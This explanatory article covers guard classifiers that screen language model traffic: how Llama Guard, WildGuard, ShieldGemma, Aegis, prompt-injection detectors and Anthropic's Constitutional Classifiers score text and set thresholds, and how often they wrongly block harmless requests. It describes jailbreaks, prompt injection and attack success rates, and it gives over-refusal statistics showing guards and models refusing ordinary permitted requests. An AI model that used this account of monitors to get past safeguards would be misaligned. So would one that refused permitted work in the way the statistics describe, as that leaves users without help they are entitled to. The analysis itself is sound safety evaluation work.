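# Over-flagging by Guard Classifiers Around Language Models

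## What a guard classifier does and how its false alarms are counted

A guard classifier is a model that scores text entering or leaving a large language model for harm and can trigger a block when the score is high. It is separate from the model it protects, which is called the guarded model. Companies that run chatbots use guards to stop the very small number of exchanges that are dangerous, such as a request for help making a nerve agent. Guards also stop people who mean no harm, such as a chemistry student revising for an exam. A guard that does this often is over-flagging. Over-refusal is a broader term that covers every refusal of a harmless request, whether the guard blocked it or the guarded model declined it.

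*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reported that an early prototype guard refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported a figure of 0.05% for a successor. Both teams work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The two figures measure different things, a problem that affects much of the published evidence on guards.

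Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, and they add guards to stop jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get past that training and draw out content the model would otherwise withhold. A universal jailbreak is a single strategy that works on most harmful questions in a domain. Sharma and colleagues treat this kind as the main danger, because a person without scientific training who wants to carry out a long process needs dependable answers at nearly every step and cannot check them. Anthropic's post announcing the work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), describes a test with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, in which 86% of attacks succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4% succeeded when guards were added. The test set leaned towards attacks that already worked well, so 86% overstates how often a casual attacker would succeed. Developers can also retrain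 a guard for a new threat without changing the model behind it.

### Before, during and after the answer

An input classifier scores the user's prompt before the guarded model starts to write. If it flags the prompt, the user gets a refusal and the model never answers. An output classifier scores the model's answer. The simplest kind waits for the full answer and withholds it if the score is too high. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) built Llama Guard, an open guard from Meta that does both jobs with one model. An instruction included with the conversation tells it whether to classify the user's message or the assistant's reply. They treated these as separate tasks because users mostly ask for information and assistants mostly supply it.

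Chat products usually show an answer while the model is still writing it, and a guard that checked only finished answers would make users wait. The output classifier of Sharma and colleagues therefore produces a new score at every token (a word or a piece of a word) and cuts the answer off as soon as one score passes the limit. In a test on 10,000 outputs from attacks, 117 of the answers it cut off had already revealed harmful information. Unlike a false alarm at the input, a false alarm at this stage stops a harmless answer partway through.

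An exchange classifier checks both the prompt and the answer. The one that Cunningham and colleagues describe scores the prompt first, then scores the answer in batches of tokens as the model writes it. Each time, it scores the answer together with the prompt, because some answers look harmless on their own.

### From text to score to decision

All of these guards reduce a text to a number. Llama Guard is itself a language model, which Inan and colleagues fine-tuned to begin its reply with either "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability of that first word supplies the score. The input classifier of Sharma and colleagues works along the same lines. Their output classifier has a small extra layer that yields a number between 0 and 1 at each token, an estimate of the probability that the complete answer will turn out to be harmful. Since one high score is enough to stop the answer, what counts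 is the highest score anywhere in it:

block if max(s₁, s₂, …, s_T) > threshold

where s₁ to s_T are the scores at tokens 1 to T. In a sample of 1,000 production exchanges the average answer ran to about 607 tokens, so an ordinary reply offers some six hundred opportunities for a stray high score. For that reason alone a long harmless answer runs a greater risk of a false alarm than a short one.

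The threshold is the score above which the guard flags. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, write out a standard way of setting it. Take a calibration set C of harmless prompts, choose a false-positive budget α, and place the threshold τ so that only a share α of the harmless scores lie above it:

τ = the (1 − α) quantile of the scores s(x), for all x in C

flag x if s(x) > τ

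To allow a false-alarm rate of 5% on 200 harmless prompts, a developer sorts the prompts' scores and sets the threshold between the tenth and eleventh highest. This step uses no harmful examples, so the developer learns only afterwards how much harm the guard catches at that threshold.

Lowering the threshold catches more harmful text but also flags more harmless text, and a small increase in false alarms can bring a large increase in detections. Tehabsim and colleagues tested detectors that use the guarded model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. One detector, on Llama-2, caught 11.4% of one family of jailbreaks while flagging 5.4% of harmless prompts from real users. At a slightly lower threshold, it flagged 7.6% of the harmless prompts and caught every jailbreak in the family. When the team cut the allowed false-alarm rate from 5% to 1%, the detector's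 average catch rate over twelve families fell from 57% to 12.5%. The usual summary statistic, AUROC, does not show these changes. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. For the first family it was 0.942, which most readers would take to mean a very good detector.

For a system with two guards, Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks while the whole system stayed within fixed limits on refusals of harmless text. They measured these refusals on WildChat, a public log of about a million conversations between users and ChatGPT, and on OR-Bench, a benchmark of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The guards could add at most half a percentage point of refusals on WildChat conversations with several turns and at most five points on OR-Bench, and the system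 could refuse at most 5% of single-turn WildChat queries. The developer of a deployed guard therefore largely chooses its false-alarm rate.

### The rates

Sorting items by whether they are harmful and whether the guard flagged them gives four counts. True positives (TP) are harmful items that it flagged and false negatives (FN) are harmful items that it missed. False positives (FP), the false alarms, are harmless items that it flagged, and true negatives (TN) are harmless items that it let through. The rates are ratios of these counts:

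- true-positive rate = TP / (TP + FN)
- false-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)
- precision = TP / (TP + FP)
- flag rate = (TP + FP) / (TP + FP + TN + FN)

The true-positive rate concerns harmful items only and the false-positive rate harmless items only, so neither depends on how common harm is. Precision, the share of flags that are right, depends on it heavily. So does the flag rate in principle. If π is the share of traffic that is harmful, then

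flag rate = π × true-positive rate + (1 − π) × false-positive rate

When π is tiny, the first term is close to zero and the flag rate nearly equals the false-positive rate. Anyone who runs a guard can therefore estimate its false-positive rate by counting its flags, even though nobody has labelled millions of live conversations as harmful or harmless.

Developers tend to advertise attack success rates, the share of jailbreak attempts that obtain harmful content. A guard that blocks everything has a perfect attack success rate of 0% and a true-positive rate of 100%, but its false-positive rate is also 100%, which makes the product unusable. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) found something close to this in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, which compared several defences on several models. On Google's Gemini models, the configuration with the best safety score refused between 74% and 100% of comparable harmless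 prompts. Accuracy can also mislead, because it can make a guard that never flags anything look good. If 20 conversations in a million are harmful, such a guard is right 99.998% of the time.

### One million conversations

Suppose, for illustration, that 20 in a million conversations are harmful and that the guard catches 95% of them, flagging 19 and missing one. Suppose also that it catches the same share at each of four overall flag rates, which correspond to figures Anthropic has published for successive systems: 44% for the prototype, 1.74% and 0.38% after retraining, and 0.05% for the system of January 2026.

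| Flag rate | Conversations flagged | False alarms | Precision | Flags per harmful conversation caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44% | 440,000 | 439,981 | 0.004% | about 23,000 |
| 1.74% | 17,400 | 17,381 | 0.11% | about 920 |
| 0.38% | 3,800 | 3,781 | 0.5% | 200 |
| 0.05% | 500 | 481 | 3.8% | about 26 |

The guard catches the same number of harmful conversations in every row, but the number of false alarms varies by a factor of about 900. Even in the last row, it blocks roughly 25 harmless conversations for every harmful one. To reach one false alarm per catch, it would need a false-positive rate of about 0.0019%, or 19 in a million.

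Precision also changes with the share of conversations that are harmful, even if the guard stays the same. If 200 of the million conversations had been harmful, the guard in the last row would have caught 190 and still raised about 481 false alarms, for a precision of 28%. A precision figure from a test set in which half the items are harmful therefore gives an operator almost no information about precision on live traffic.

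Whether interrupting 25 users per catch is acceptable depends on what the catch prevents and what would have happened without the guard. A guard against mass-casualty weapons can justify a ratio that would be absurd for one that screens out rude language. Karne (2026) points out in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* that catching a request the guarded model would have refused anyway adds nothing. If the model would have refused 10 of the 19 caught conversations by itself, the guard's own contribution is nine.

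### Why published rates are hard to compare

The table treats all four percentages as flag rates per conversation, and they are not quite that.

A false alarm rate can be measured per message, conversation, session or benchmark prompt, and the choice of unit changes the figure. Suppose a guard flags 0.1% of harmless messages and a working session consists of 50 such messages. If flags are independent, a session has no false alarms with probability 0.999⁵⁰, or about 95.1%, so about 4.9% of sessions contain at least one. In practice flags cluster, because a person who works on toxins writes many messages about toxins. Clustering lowers the share of sessions with a false alarm and concentrates the false alarms on fewer people. In the extreme case, where every message in an affected session is flagged, only 0.1% of sessions are affected.

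Anthropic's two figures are hard to compare because one is measured on conversations and the other on queries. Sharma and colleagues measured their 0.38% on 5,000 conversations, while Cunningham and colleagues define their 0.05% as the proportion of queries refused. If a conversation held ten queries and flags were independent, 0.05% per query would come to about 0.5% per conversation, which is higher than 0.38%. Real flags are surely not independent, so the true rate per conversation is probably lower, but dividing 0.38% by 0.05% still does not give the size of the improvement.

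The 0.38% is also an increase, calculated by subtracting the refusal rate of the model without guards from that of the same model with them. A conversation that the model refuses by itself therefore isn't counted, even if the guard would have flagged it too. Cunningham and colleagues, however, restate the figure as a refusal rate on production traffic (the real conversations of a product's users) and compare it with their own total. The distinction matters most when the model refuses a lot without guards. On 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, the unguarded model in the study by Sharma and colleagues refused 3.6% and the guards blocked a further 3.4%, so a report could correctly give either 3.4% as the increase or 7.0% as the total.

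Anyone who operates the system can easily separate the guard's refusals from the model's. Zhang and colleagues explain that when a guard blocks an input, a fixed refusal text replaces the model's answer, so no prompt can count as both a guard block and a model refusal. The operator counts exact matches with the fixed text, then looks for the model's own refusals among the remaining responses. When Zhang and colleagues did this for one guard on sets of 100 jailbreak prompts, the guard had produced 28 to 30 of the refusals and the guarded models 33 to 45. A single published refusal rate would have attributed all of them to the guard. A developer can use the same count on harmless prompts to decide whether to retrain the guard or the model.

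Small samples give noisy estimates of flag rates. In 5,000 conversations, a rise of 0.38 percentage points amounts to 19 conversations, and Anthropic acknowledged that the rise was not statistically significant. A guard that flags 0.05% of conversations would flag two or three in a sample of that size. To measure such a low rate, Cunningham and colleagues used a shadow deployment throughout December 2025, in which the classifier ran on live traffic and recorded its decisions without acting on them.

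The choice of prompts probably affects a guard's measured false-positive rate more than anything else. Production traffic is mostly mundane. WildChat is public and contains prompts from real users, but they were using a different product, and its harmless prompts were labeled automatically. OR-Bench and XSTest are designed to provoke mistakes, and XSTest does so with safe prompts that contain words associated with harm. Even within OR-Bench, Zhang and colleagues found that the false-positive rates of three guards differed by a factor of six between the adversarially selected hard set and a set of ordinary harmless prompts. The guards in the study by Sharma and colleagues added 0.38 percentage points of refusals on general traffic. With the same thresholds, they had a false-positive rate of 1.50% on the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, and 26.05% on those in GPQA, a set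 of graduate-level science questions.

A threshold set on one kind of harmless text may produce a different false-alarm rate on another. Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated one detector to flag 5% of prompts from Dolly, a curated instruction dataset, and then ran it on harmless prompts from ToxicChat, a dataset of prompts typed by real users. It flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of them, depending on the guarded model. The detector gave the Dolly prompts lower scores than the ToxicChat ones, so the threshold was too low for real prompts. Calibrating on an equally small number of ToxicChat prompts gave a lower rate, so the gap came from the kind of text rather than the sample size. The experiment covers only detectors that read activations on four older open models, and the size of the increase may differ for commercial guards. Still, it suggests that false-alarm rates measured only on curated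 prompts may be too low.

The meaning of "flag" also varies. Karne sets each guard's threshold so that it flags 1% of 10,000 harmless WildChat prompts, then uses "flag rate" for the share of harmful requests that the guard flags, so a higher rate is better. In a cascade, a first classifier that uses little compute flags suspicious cases for a stronger second one to check. Cunningham and colleagues' first-stage probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, roughly a hundred times the share that the system went on to refuse. Other products fall back to a less capable model when a request is flagged, so a user may still get a usable answer to a wrongly flagged question.

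## Llama Guard and the other open guard models of 2023 and 2024

Meta released Llama Guard in December 2023, and most open guard models of the following year kept its design. Their developers fine-tuned a general language model on labelled conversations and used the probability of its first word as the harm score. Anyone could download these models, run them and adjust the threshold. The models are now outdated, but their developers published a good deal about categories, labels and training data, which makes it possible to trace where the false alarms came from. The section "Open guard models tested on harmless text in 2025 and 2026" covers newer open guards and later tests of these ones.

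### How Llama Guard works

In 2023 a company that wanted to screen a chatbot could use a moderation service built for online comments, such as OpenAI's moderation API or Google's Perspective API. Inan and colleagues objected that each of these services enforced a fixed policy, so a customer could not change what counted as harmful. In Llama Guard the policy is part of the input. On every call the model receives a list of harm categories, an instruction to judge either the user or the assistant, the conversation, and the format for its reply.

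Meta's list has six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, regulated or controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. Each has a short description of what a message should not do and what it can do. For example, a message may discuss violence but may not encourage it. When the guard model outputs "unsafe", it adds a line with the codes of the violated categories. In Meta's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo. The question is safe, but the answer is unsafe under criminal planning.

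One call gives one score for the whole list of categories. To get a score for each category, an operator has to run the model once per category, with only that category in the list.

The training data came from a public Anthropic dataset of human preferences about harmlessness. Inan and colleagues kept only the first user message of each conversation and had one of Meta's Llama models write new answers, some cooperative and some refusing. Meta's red team, which tests its models by attacking them, then labelled every prompt and answer. Of the resulting 13,997 pairs, three quarters were used for training and one quarter for testing. About 52% of the prompts and 47% of the answers were labelled safe. To keep running costs low, Meta used the smallest Llama 2 model, with 7 billion parameters, as the base.

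The team trained Llama Guard to judge text by the categories listed in its prompt rather than by a general notion of harm. In some training examples, it deleted categories that the text did not violate. In others, it deleted the categories that the text did violate and changed the label to "safe". A deployer who does not mind talk of drugs can therefore, at least in principle, delete that category and get fewer flags.

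Inan and colleagues compared guards by the area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPRC. The curve shows how precision changes with recall, the share of harmful items the guard catches, as the threshold moves. A perfect guard has an AUPRC of 1. A guard that scores items at random has an AUPRC roughly equal to the share of harmful items in the test set, so the same AUPRC can be poor on one set and good on another.

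Llama Guard scored 0.945 for prompts and 0.953 for answers on Meta's own test set. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, 1,680 texts labelled under OpenAI's categories, it scored 0.847, slightly behind OpenAI's own API at 0.856. On ToxicChat it scored 0.626, ahead of OpenAI's API at 0.588 and Perspective at 0.532. These were good results for a new tool, since Llama Guard had seen no training examples from either outside dataset. But ToxicChat is the set made of real users' prompts, and the fall from 0.945 to 0.626 was the first sign that a high score on a developer's own test is a poor guide to performance in live use.

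None of these figures is a false-positive rate, and Inan and colleagues did not publish one. It can be calculated from the precision and recall (another name for the true-positive rate) they published for a threshold of 0.5, if the test set had the same mix of harmful and harmless examples as the whole dataset. For prompts, precision was 0.880 and recall 0.864. Of every 1,000 prompts, about 484 would be harmful and 516 harmless. The guard would catch 418 of the harmful ones and, at that precision, wrongly flag 57 of the harmless ones, a false-positive rate of about 11%. The rate for answers is also about 11%. The harmless prompts in this test came from the same collection as the harmful ones, so ordinary traffic would probably have caused fewer false alarms. Even so, a rate anywhere near 11% would have been far too high for a general chat product.

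The same calculation gives about 35% for GPT-4, which Inan and colleagues used as a guard, and about 3% for OpenAI's moderation API, which caught only a quarter of the harmful prompts.

### What the successors changed

NVIDIA was the first to treat doubtful cases as a separate problem. *AEGIS* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2024) introduced a longer list of 13 main harm categories and a "Needs Caution" label for texts that annotators could not clearly call safe or unsafe. The team then fine-tuned two versions of Llama Guard on about 11,000 newly labelled samples, a defensive one trained to classify "Needs Caution" texts as unsafe and a permissive one trained to classify them as safe.

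On NVIDIA's own test set, which its annotators labelled, the defensive and permissive versions both had an AUPRC of 0.941, so they ranked texts about equally well. The stricter, defensive version had the higher F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall), at 0.85 against 0.76. The permissive version had the higher F1 on OpenAI's dataset, at 0.77 against 0.68, and on ToxicChat, at 0.68 against 0.64.

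Ghosh and colleagues also proposed a way to choose between guards after deployment. Several guards run side by side, each starting with a weight of 1, and the system picks one at random in proportion to the weights. A reviewer then says what the right verdict was, and guards that were wrong lose weight:

new weight = old weight × exp(−η × loss)

Here η sets how fast the system learns. On OpenAI's dataset, with GPT-4 acting as the reviewer, the system approached the performance of the best single guard. A company whose users often complained about false alarms could use the system to shift towards the permissive version. It would need people to review the verdicts, though, and Ghosh and colleagues don't report false-alarm rates before and after adaptation.

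Meta rebuilt its guard model on Llama 3 in April 2024. *llama guard 2 8b*, a page from AIML API, which sells access to models, reports an F1 of 0.915 and a false-positive rate of 4.0% for Llama Guard 2 on internal test sets. Llama Guard 3 followed in July. According to *Llama-Guard-3-8B GGUF Models*, a copy of the model card on Hugging Face, it covers 14 categories from a hazard list by the industry body MLCommons, works in eight languages, and can also check search and code-interpreter calls. To reduce false positives, Meta added harmless prompts that language models tend to refuse to the training data.

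According to the model card reproduced in Microsoft Azure's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, the guard has much lower false-positive rates than Llama Guard 2 and GPT-4 on Meta's internal test. On XSTest, the card reports the same F1 as Llama Guard 2 with a lower false-positive rate. On a fixed test set, a guard can match another's F1 with fewer false positives only if it also catches somewhat less harmful content, so the XSTest result looks more like the effect of a higher threshold than of a better classifier.

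WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024), was the most direct attempt to reduce over-flagging through training data. It is a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained on 86,759 items to judge whether a prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal. The training data includes generated harmless prompts that look like dangerous ones, following the categories of XSTest, and others on sensitive but safe topics. A guard that sees only harmful requests written as jailbreaks can learn to flag the style, so the data also includes nearly equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests rewritten in that style (11,289 and 11,411 among the items without an answer).

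Google's entry came in July 2024. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ShieldGemma*, fine-tuned Gemma 2 models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters to answer one question at a time, such as whether a message breaks the rule against hate speech. The first word is "Yes" or "No", and the score compares their likelihoods:

score = (exp(LL(Yes)/T) + α) / (exp(LL(Yes)/T) + exp(LL(No)/T) + 2α)

LL is the log likelihood, T is a temperature that sharpens or flattens the score, and α pulls the score towards one half. In the published tests T was 1 and α was 0, so the score was the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". The overall score is the highest score across harm types, so each added category creates another chance of a false alarm, as each added token does in a long answer.

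| Guard | F1 its developer reported | Test set | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.872 prompts, 0.884 answers | Meta's own, about 3,500 pairs | not reported; about 11% by the arithmetic above |
| Aegis, defensive | 0.85 | NVIDIA's own, 1,199 conversations | not reported |
| Aegis, permissive | 0.76 | the same | not reported |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.915 | Meta's internal sets | 4.0% |
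| WildGuard | 0.889 prompts, 0.754 answers | WildGuardTest, 1,725 pairs | not reported |
| Llama Guard 3 | same as Llama Guard 2 | XSTest | lower than Llama Guard 2 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.828 prompts, 0.753 answers | Google's own, 4,500 items in all | not reported |

The F1 column can't be used to rank the guards, because nearly every developer tested on data labelled under its own rules. The original Llama Guard got an F1 of 0.872 for prompts in Meta's own test, but 0.560 when Rao and colleagues ran it on WildGuardTest.

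F1 also ignores harmless items that a guard correctly lets through, so a guard that flags too much can still score well on a test set made up mostly of harmful items. NVIDIA's test set had 639 unsafe conversations, 412 safe ones and 148 marked "Needs Caution". If the "Needs Caution" conversations count as unsafe, a guard that flagged every conversation would have an F1 of 0.79, higher than the permissive version's 0.76. The defensive Aegis also flagged all 100 prompts in the SimpleSafetyTests benchmark, but that set contains no harmless prompts, so it can't measure over-flagging.

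### Guards as jailbreak defences

A few tests from this period did measure how guards affected harmless requests. Rao and colleagues used several open guards to check the prompts and responses of Tulu 2, an open chat model, and replaced the answer with a refusal whenever a guard flagged either one. They used 2,000 harmful jailbreak prompts and 250 harmless prompts written in the same style, and repeated the test on a version of Tulu 2 with extra safety training. MD-Judge, the only guard in the table below that is not from the families above, judged the prompt and answer together.

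| Guard added | Tulu 2: attacks that succeeded | Tulu 2: harmless prompts refused | Safety-trained: attacks that succeeded | Safety-trained: harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 79.8% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| WildGuard | 2.4% | 0.4% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 53.1% | 0.8% | 1.9% | 1.6% |
| Aegis, permissive | 32.7% | 3.6% | 1.7% | 4.0% |
| MD-Judge | 25.7% | 4.4% | 1.9% | 10.1% |
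| Aegis, defensive | 12.4% | 16.0% | 0.9% | 16.8% |

The two Aegis rows give the clearest comparison, since the guards differ only in how they were trained to treat doubtful cases. On plain Tulu 2, treating those cases as unsafe cut successful attacks from 32.7% to 12.4% and raised refusals of harmless prompts from 3.6% to 16.0%. Some operators would accept that tradeoff on an undefended model. The tradeoff was much worse on the safety-trained model, where the defensive guard cut successful attacks by 1.4 percentage points and raised refusals by 15.6 points. Any deployer whose model already refuses most attacks faces this second tradeoff.

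WildGuard's results are impressive, but it had an advantage. The test prompts came from WildJailbreak, and the Allen Institute team had used the same jailbreak-writing method to produce much of WildGuard's training data. The other guards had not been trained on prompts like these. The harmless set is also small, at 250 prompts. On plain Tulu 2, WildGuard refused one of them and Llama Guard 2 refused two, which is not a meaningful difference, while the defensive Aegis refused 40.

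In a jailbreak test by Ghosh and colleagues, fine-tuning Llama Guard cut one attack's success rate against it from 67% to 33%. The test included no harmless prompts, so it can't show whether the guard had become more accurate or just more likely to flag any prompt.

### Why these guards flagged harmless text

Much of the over-flagging began with the category definitions. A guard applies the rules of whoever labelled its training data, which may not suit the product it protects. Suppose a customer of a hunting shop asks its chatbot what paperwork he needs to buy a rifle. Meta's first list prohibits only the illegal acquisition, creation or use of guns. Google's category of dangerous content includes "accessing or building firearms" as an example, without the word "illegal", so a guard that follows it could reasonably flag the customer. Aegis had even stricter rules for personal data and swearing.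 Its guidelines prohibit messages that mention a name, address or phone number, and they count swear words aimed at nobody as profanity. A job applicant who pastes in her contact details for a cover letter therefore breaks the rules, as does a man cursing his printer.

Rao and colleagues acknowledged that a guard built on a different list of harms may do badly on their test because its developer defined "harm" differently. Llama Guard lets a deployer narrow the gap by rewriting the list. On OpenAI's dataset, its AUPRC rose from 0.837 with Meta's categories to 0.847 with OpenAI's, and to 0.872 with a few examples per category, which was better than OpenAI's own API. The gain is modest, and fine-tuning on the deployer's data helps more. On ToxicChat, Llama Guard needed only a fifth of the training set to match a plain Llama 2 trained on all of it.

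Labels for borderline cases push a guard towards flagging. In the full Aegis dataset, annotators marked 10,085 conversations safe and 3,461 "Needs Caution". They were told to consider tone and to ask whether the text made them uncomfortable. That is a sensible way to find subtle abuse, but it also catches a lot of harmless writing, such as a scene from a crime novel or an angry letter that its author will never send. The defensive guard was trained to treat every "Needs Caution" case as unsafe.

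Meta's rule on self-harm went further. If a person expresses or implies an intent to harm themselves, any reply that does not link to health resources counts as inappropriate, "even if entirely supportive". The rule would therefore prohibit a reply most people would call kind, such as "I'm so sorry, that sounds exhausting, do you want to tell me what happened?" Meta had a defensible reason to insist on the link, but a guard trained on that label will block harmless answers, and an evaluation that uses the same label will count each block as correct.

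Annotators often disagreed about such cases as well. NVIDIA's agreed about 74% of the time. The Allen Institute's had a kappa (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect) of 0.55 on whether a prompt was harmful and 0.50 on whether an answer was. At that level of agreement, some of the false alarms a benchmark counts are reasonable disagreements with its labels.

Google's method for training ShieldGemma gave doubtful cases even more weight. Zeng and colleagues generated most of their training texts with a language model and kept mainly those about which an earlier model was least sure. One such text, found in a search for hate speech, is a restaurant worker's request for a report on how hot-headed and bossy head chefs are. Three raters voted on each text's label. If two had labeled this one harassment, the guard would have learned to flag ordinary complaints about a boss. Selecting hard cases makes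 good use of annotators' time, but it means that a few thousand close calls determine the boundary between what is flagged and what is not. Zeng and colleagues warned that ShieldGemma's interpretation of its policies "may be overly conservative" and advised users to adjust the thresholds.

The advice was needed because of how these projects chose thresholds. Google reported the best F1 across all thresholds, and Meta reported figures at 0.5. Both test sets had a far larger share of harmful items than real traffic does. Suppose a guard catches 90% of harmful prompts and flags 10% of harmless ones at a low threshold, but catches 80% and flags 1% at a higher one. On a test set of 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, the low threshold gives an F1 of 0.90 and the high one 0.88, so a developer who maximises F1 picks the low one. In the earlier example of a million conversations, 20 of them harmful,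 the low threshold catches 18 and raises about 100,000 false alarms, while the high one catches 16 and raises about 10,000. A parent's question about how much paracetamol is dangerous for a toddler may well score between the two thresholds, so whether she gets an answer depends on which one the developer picked.

Guard models do better when their training data includes real prompts. WildGuard's training data included 1,888 prompts from public logs of real conversations, about 2% of the total. When Rao and colleagues removed them and retrained the model, its F1 score on ToxicChat fell by 10.3 points.

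The most familiar false alarms come from single words. Rao and colleagues give the example "How to kill a Python process?", in which "kill" means stopping a program. A guard trained on data where "kill" appears mostly in threats may flag the question because of that word alone. Developers can guess at this problem from examples, but measuring it takes a test set of harmless sentences that deliberately contain suspicious words. The best such test set of the period came from work on a related kind of guard.

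### Trigger words and prompt-injection detectors

A prompt injection is text that tries to make a language model ignore its instructions and follow new ones. Prompt injection detectors are input classifiers, usually far smaller than Llama Guard and fast enough to check every message. Li and Liu (2024) showed in *InjecGuard* that popular detectors flagged harmless sentences largely because they contained particular words, and called this over-defence.

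They built their test set, NotInject, from words that ranked much higher by frequency in a collection of attacks than in a collection of ordinary prompts. A language model and three people with security expertise removed words unrelated to attacks. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless sentences, 113 each with one, two and three of the remaining words, and people checked every sentence. Like XSTest, the set is deliberately hard, so guard models would wrongly flag a far larger share of it than of normal traffic.

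Li and Liu also measured other harmless prompts, from a public injection benchmark and from WildGuard's test set, and the share of attacks that each detector caught. They gave the general-purpose models the same job by instruction. The counts and flag percentages here are worked out from the accuracies they published:

| Detector | NotInject sentences flagged, of 339 | Other harmless prompts flagged | Attacks caught |
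|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard (Meta) | 336 | 73% | 97% |
| Deepset | 321 | 66% | 92% |
| Fmops | 320 | 65% | 94% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 147 | 14% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 45 | 9% | 79% |
| LakeraGuard (commercial) | 42 | 9% | 53% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 1 | 5% | 28% |
| InjecGuard | 43 | 14% | 77% |

Li and Liu describe the open detectors as close to random guessing, but that is true only of ProtectAI v2. The other three did much worse than random guessing. Their high catch rates mean little because they also flagged about two thirds or more of the harmless prompts that weren't chosen for their vocabulary. Llama Guard 3 did very well on harmless text but caught only about a quarter of the attacks, probably because Meta built it to detect harmful content, not injections.

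In one example, ProtectAI v2 received a question about whether it is all right to ignore a warning in some code. It put nearly all of its attention, the weight a model gives to each word, on "ignore" and wrongly classified the question as an attack.

Li and Liu trained a detector on 61,089 harmless and 15,666 malicious examples, then ran every entry in its vocabulary through it, one at a time. A single word cannot be an attack, so any word the detector flagged was one it had wrongly associated with attacks. GPT-4o-mini wrote 1,000 harmless sentences using those words, and the team added them to the data and retrained the detector from scratch. The share of NotInject sentences it passed rose from 64% to 87%, and the share of attacks it caught rose from 76.0% to 77.4%. An older method for removing such associations reached a similar 87% on NotInject but lowered the share of attacks caught to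 65.5%. Adding the new sentences to the already trained model raised the share of NotInject sentences passed to only 68%.

An intermediate step in the same experiment shows how developers can create this problem without noticing if they track only attacks. Before the repair, the team had added 435 generated samples to cover attacks hidden in formats such as emails and spreadsheets. The catch rate rose by almost six percentage points, but the share of NotInject sentences that passed fell by almost eleven.

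The improvement may be slightly overstated, because GPT-4o-mini wrote both the repair sentences and the test sentences from the same instructions, so the detector trained on material similar to the test. The detector also still flagged about one in seven of the other harmless prompts, which is too many for a product with ordinary users. Li and Liu concede that 339 general sentences may understate the problem in fields such as medicine and finance, where alarming words are routine.

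Meta has since retired the detector that came last on NotInject. Meta's *prompt guard* directs developers to Prompt Guard 2, which comes in two sizes. The smaller is for English text and limited computing resources.

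## The prototype Constitutional Classifiers that refused 44% of traffic

The open guards of 2023 and 2024 screened for many kinds of harm, but in 2024 Anthropic built a pair of very strict guards that screened only for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Sharma and colleagues reported in January 2025 that nobody found a universal jailbreak against these guards in two months of paid attacks, but that the guards also refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A guard that refuses so much traffic will block many attacks by accident, so the result of the attacks is hard to interpret without an estimate of how many.

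### Training data written from rules

Meta trained Llama Guard on conversations that its red team had labelled by hand. Sharma and colleagues instead started from a constitution, a plain-English list of the kinds of content a guard should allow and forbid. The only constitution they print is for a later guard against chemical weapons, but it shows the format. The forbidden list includes acquiring, producing and weaponising the chemicals that the Chemical Weapons Convention controls most tightly. The allowed list includes the chemistry of baking, school laboratory procedures and "very basic or vague information about chemical weapons".

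The team then used a "helpful-only" model, which Anthropic had trained to follow instructions but not to refuse, to turn the list into examples. They chose it because an ordinary Claude would have declined to write much of the data. The model wrote queries for every category, then harmful and harmless answers to them, and another model filtered out accidental refusals. The team made more examples by translating and paraphrasing these and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. A developer using this method can respond to a new threat by editing the list, without collecting and labelling new conversations.

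The synthetic examples cover only what the list's writers thought of. For the prototype, other kinds of harmless conversation came from datasets that Anthropic had collected for preference modelling, which is training a model to predict which of two answers people prefer. None of the harmless text came from the production traffic that the guards would be judged on. That was probably a handicap, because WildGuard's score on real users' prompts had depended heavily on a small number of such prompts in its training data.

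The prototype's list of allowed topics may also have been limited. Sharma and colleagues write in one passage that they "substantially expanded" the harmless part of the constitution for the later guard, and in another that they improved on the prototype by explicitly including a harmless part.

The prototype's training set also contained attacks written by a language model, a method called automated red teaming. At first the team kept every attack that drew harmful text from the target model. Classifiers trained on that set refused too much, and many of the attacks had never obtained an answer to the original question. The team then kept only attacks whose answers overlapped with the helpful-only model's answers. To balance these attacks, it added about as many harmless questions on the same subjects, such as what sarin gas is and whether international law bans chemical weapons. The attacks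 and harmless questions together generally made up less than 2% of the training examples.

Even so, the team left this material out of the training data for the later chemical-weapons guard because some of the supposedly harmless examples were too close to the forbidden categories. A guard can't learn a consistent rule from nearly identical questions with opposite labels, and a developer who cares most about attacks will respond to the uncertainty by lowering the threshold for flagging.

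### The input classifier

Anthropic fine-tuned both guards from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model they protected, which made them expensive to run. Anthropic's post on the work lists two problems with the prototype, its high cost and its refusal of too many harmless queries.

The input classifier places the user's whole input in a template that describes the task and ends with an unfinished sentence about whether the dialogue was harmful. As in Llama Guard, the probability of the next word gives the score. This single score has to cover a lot of text, since inputs averaged about 19,300 tokens in the production sample whose answers averaged 607 tokens.

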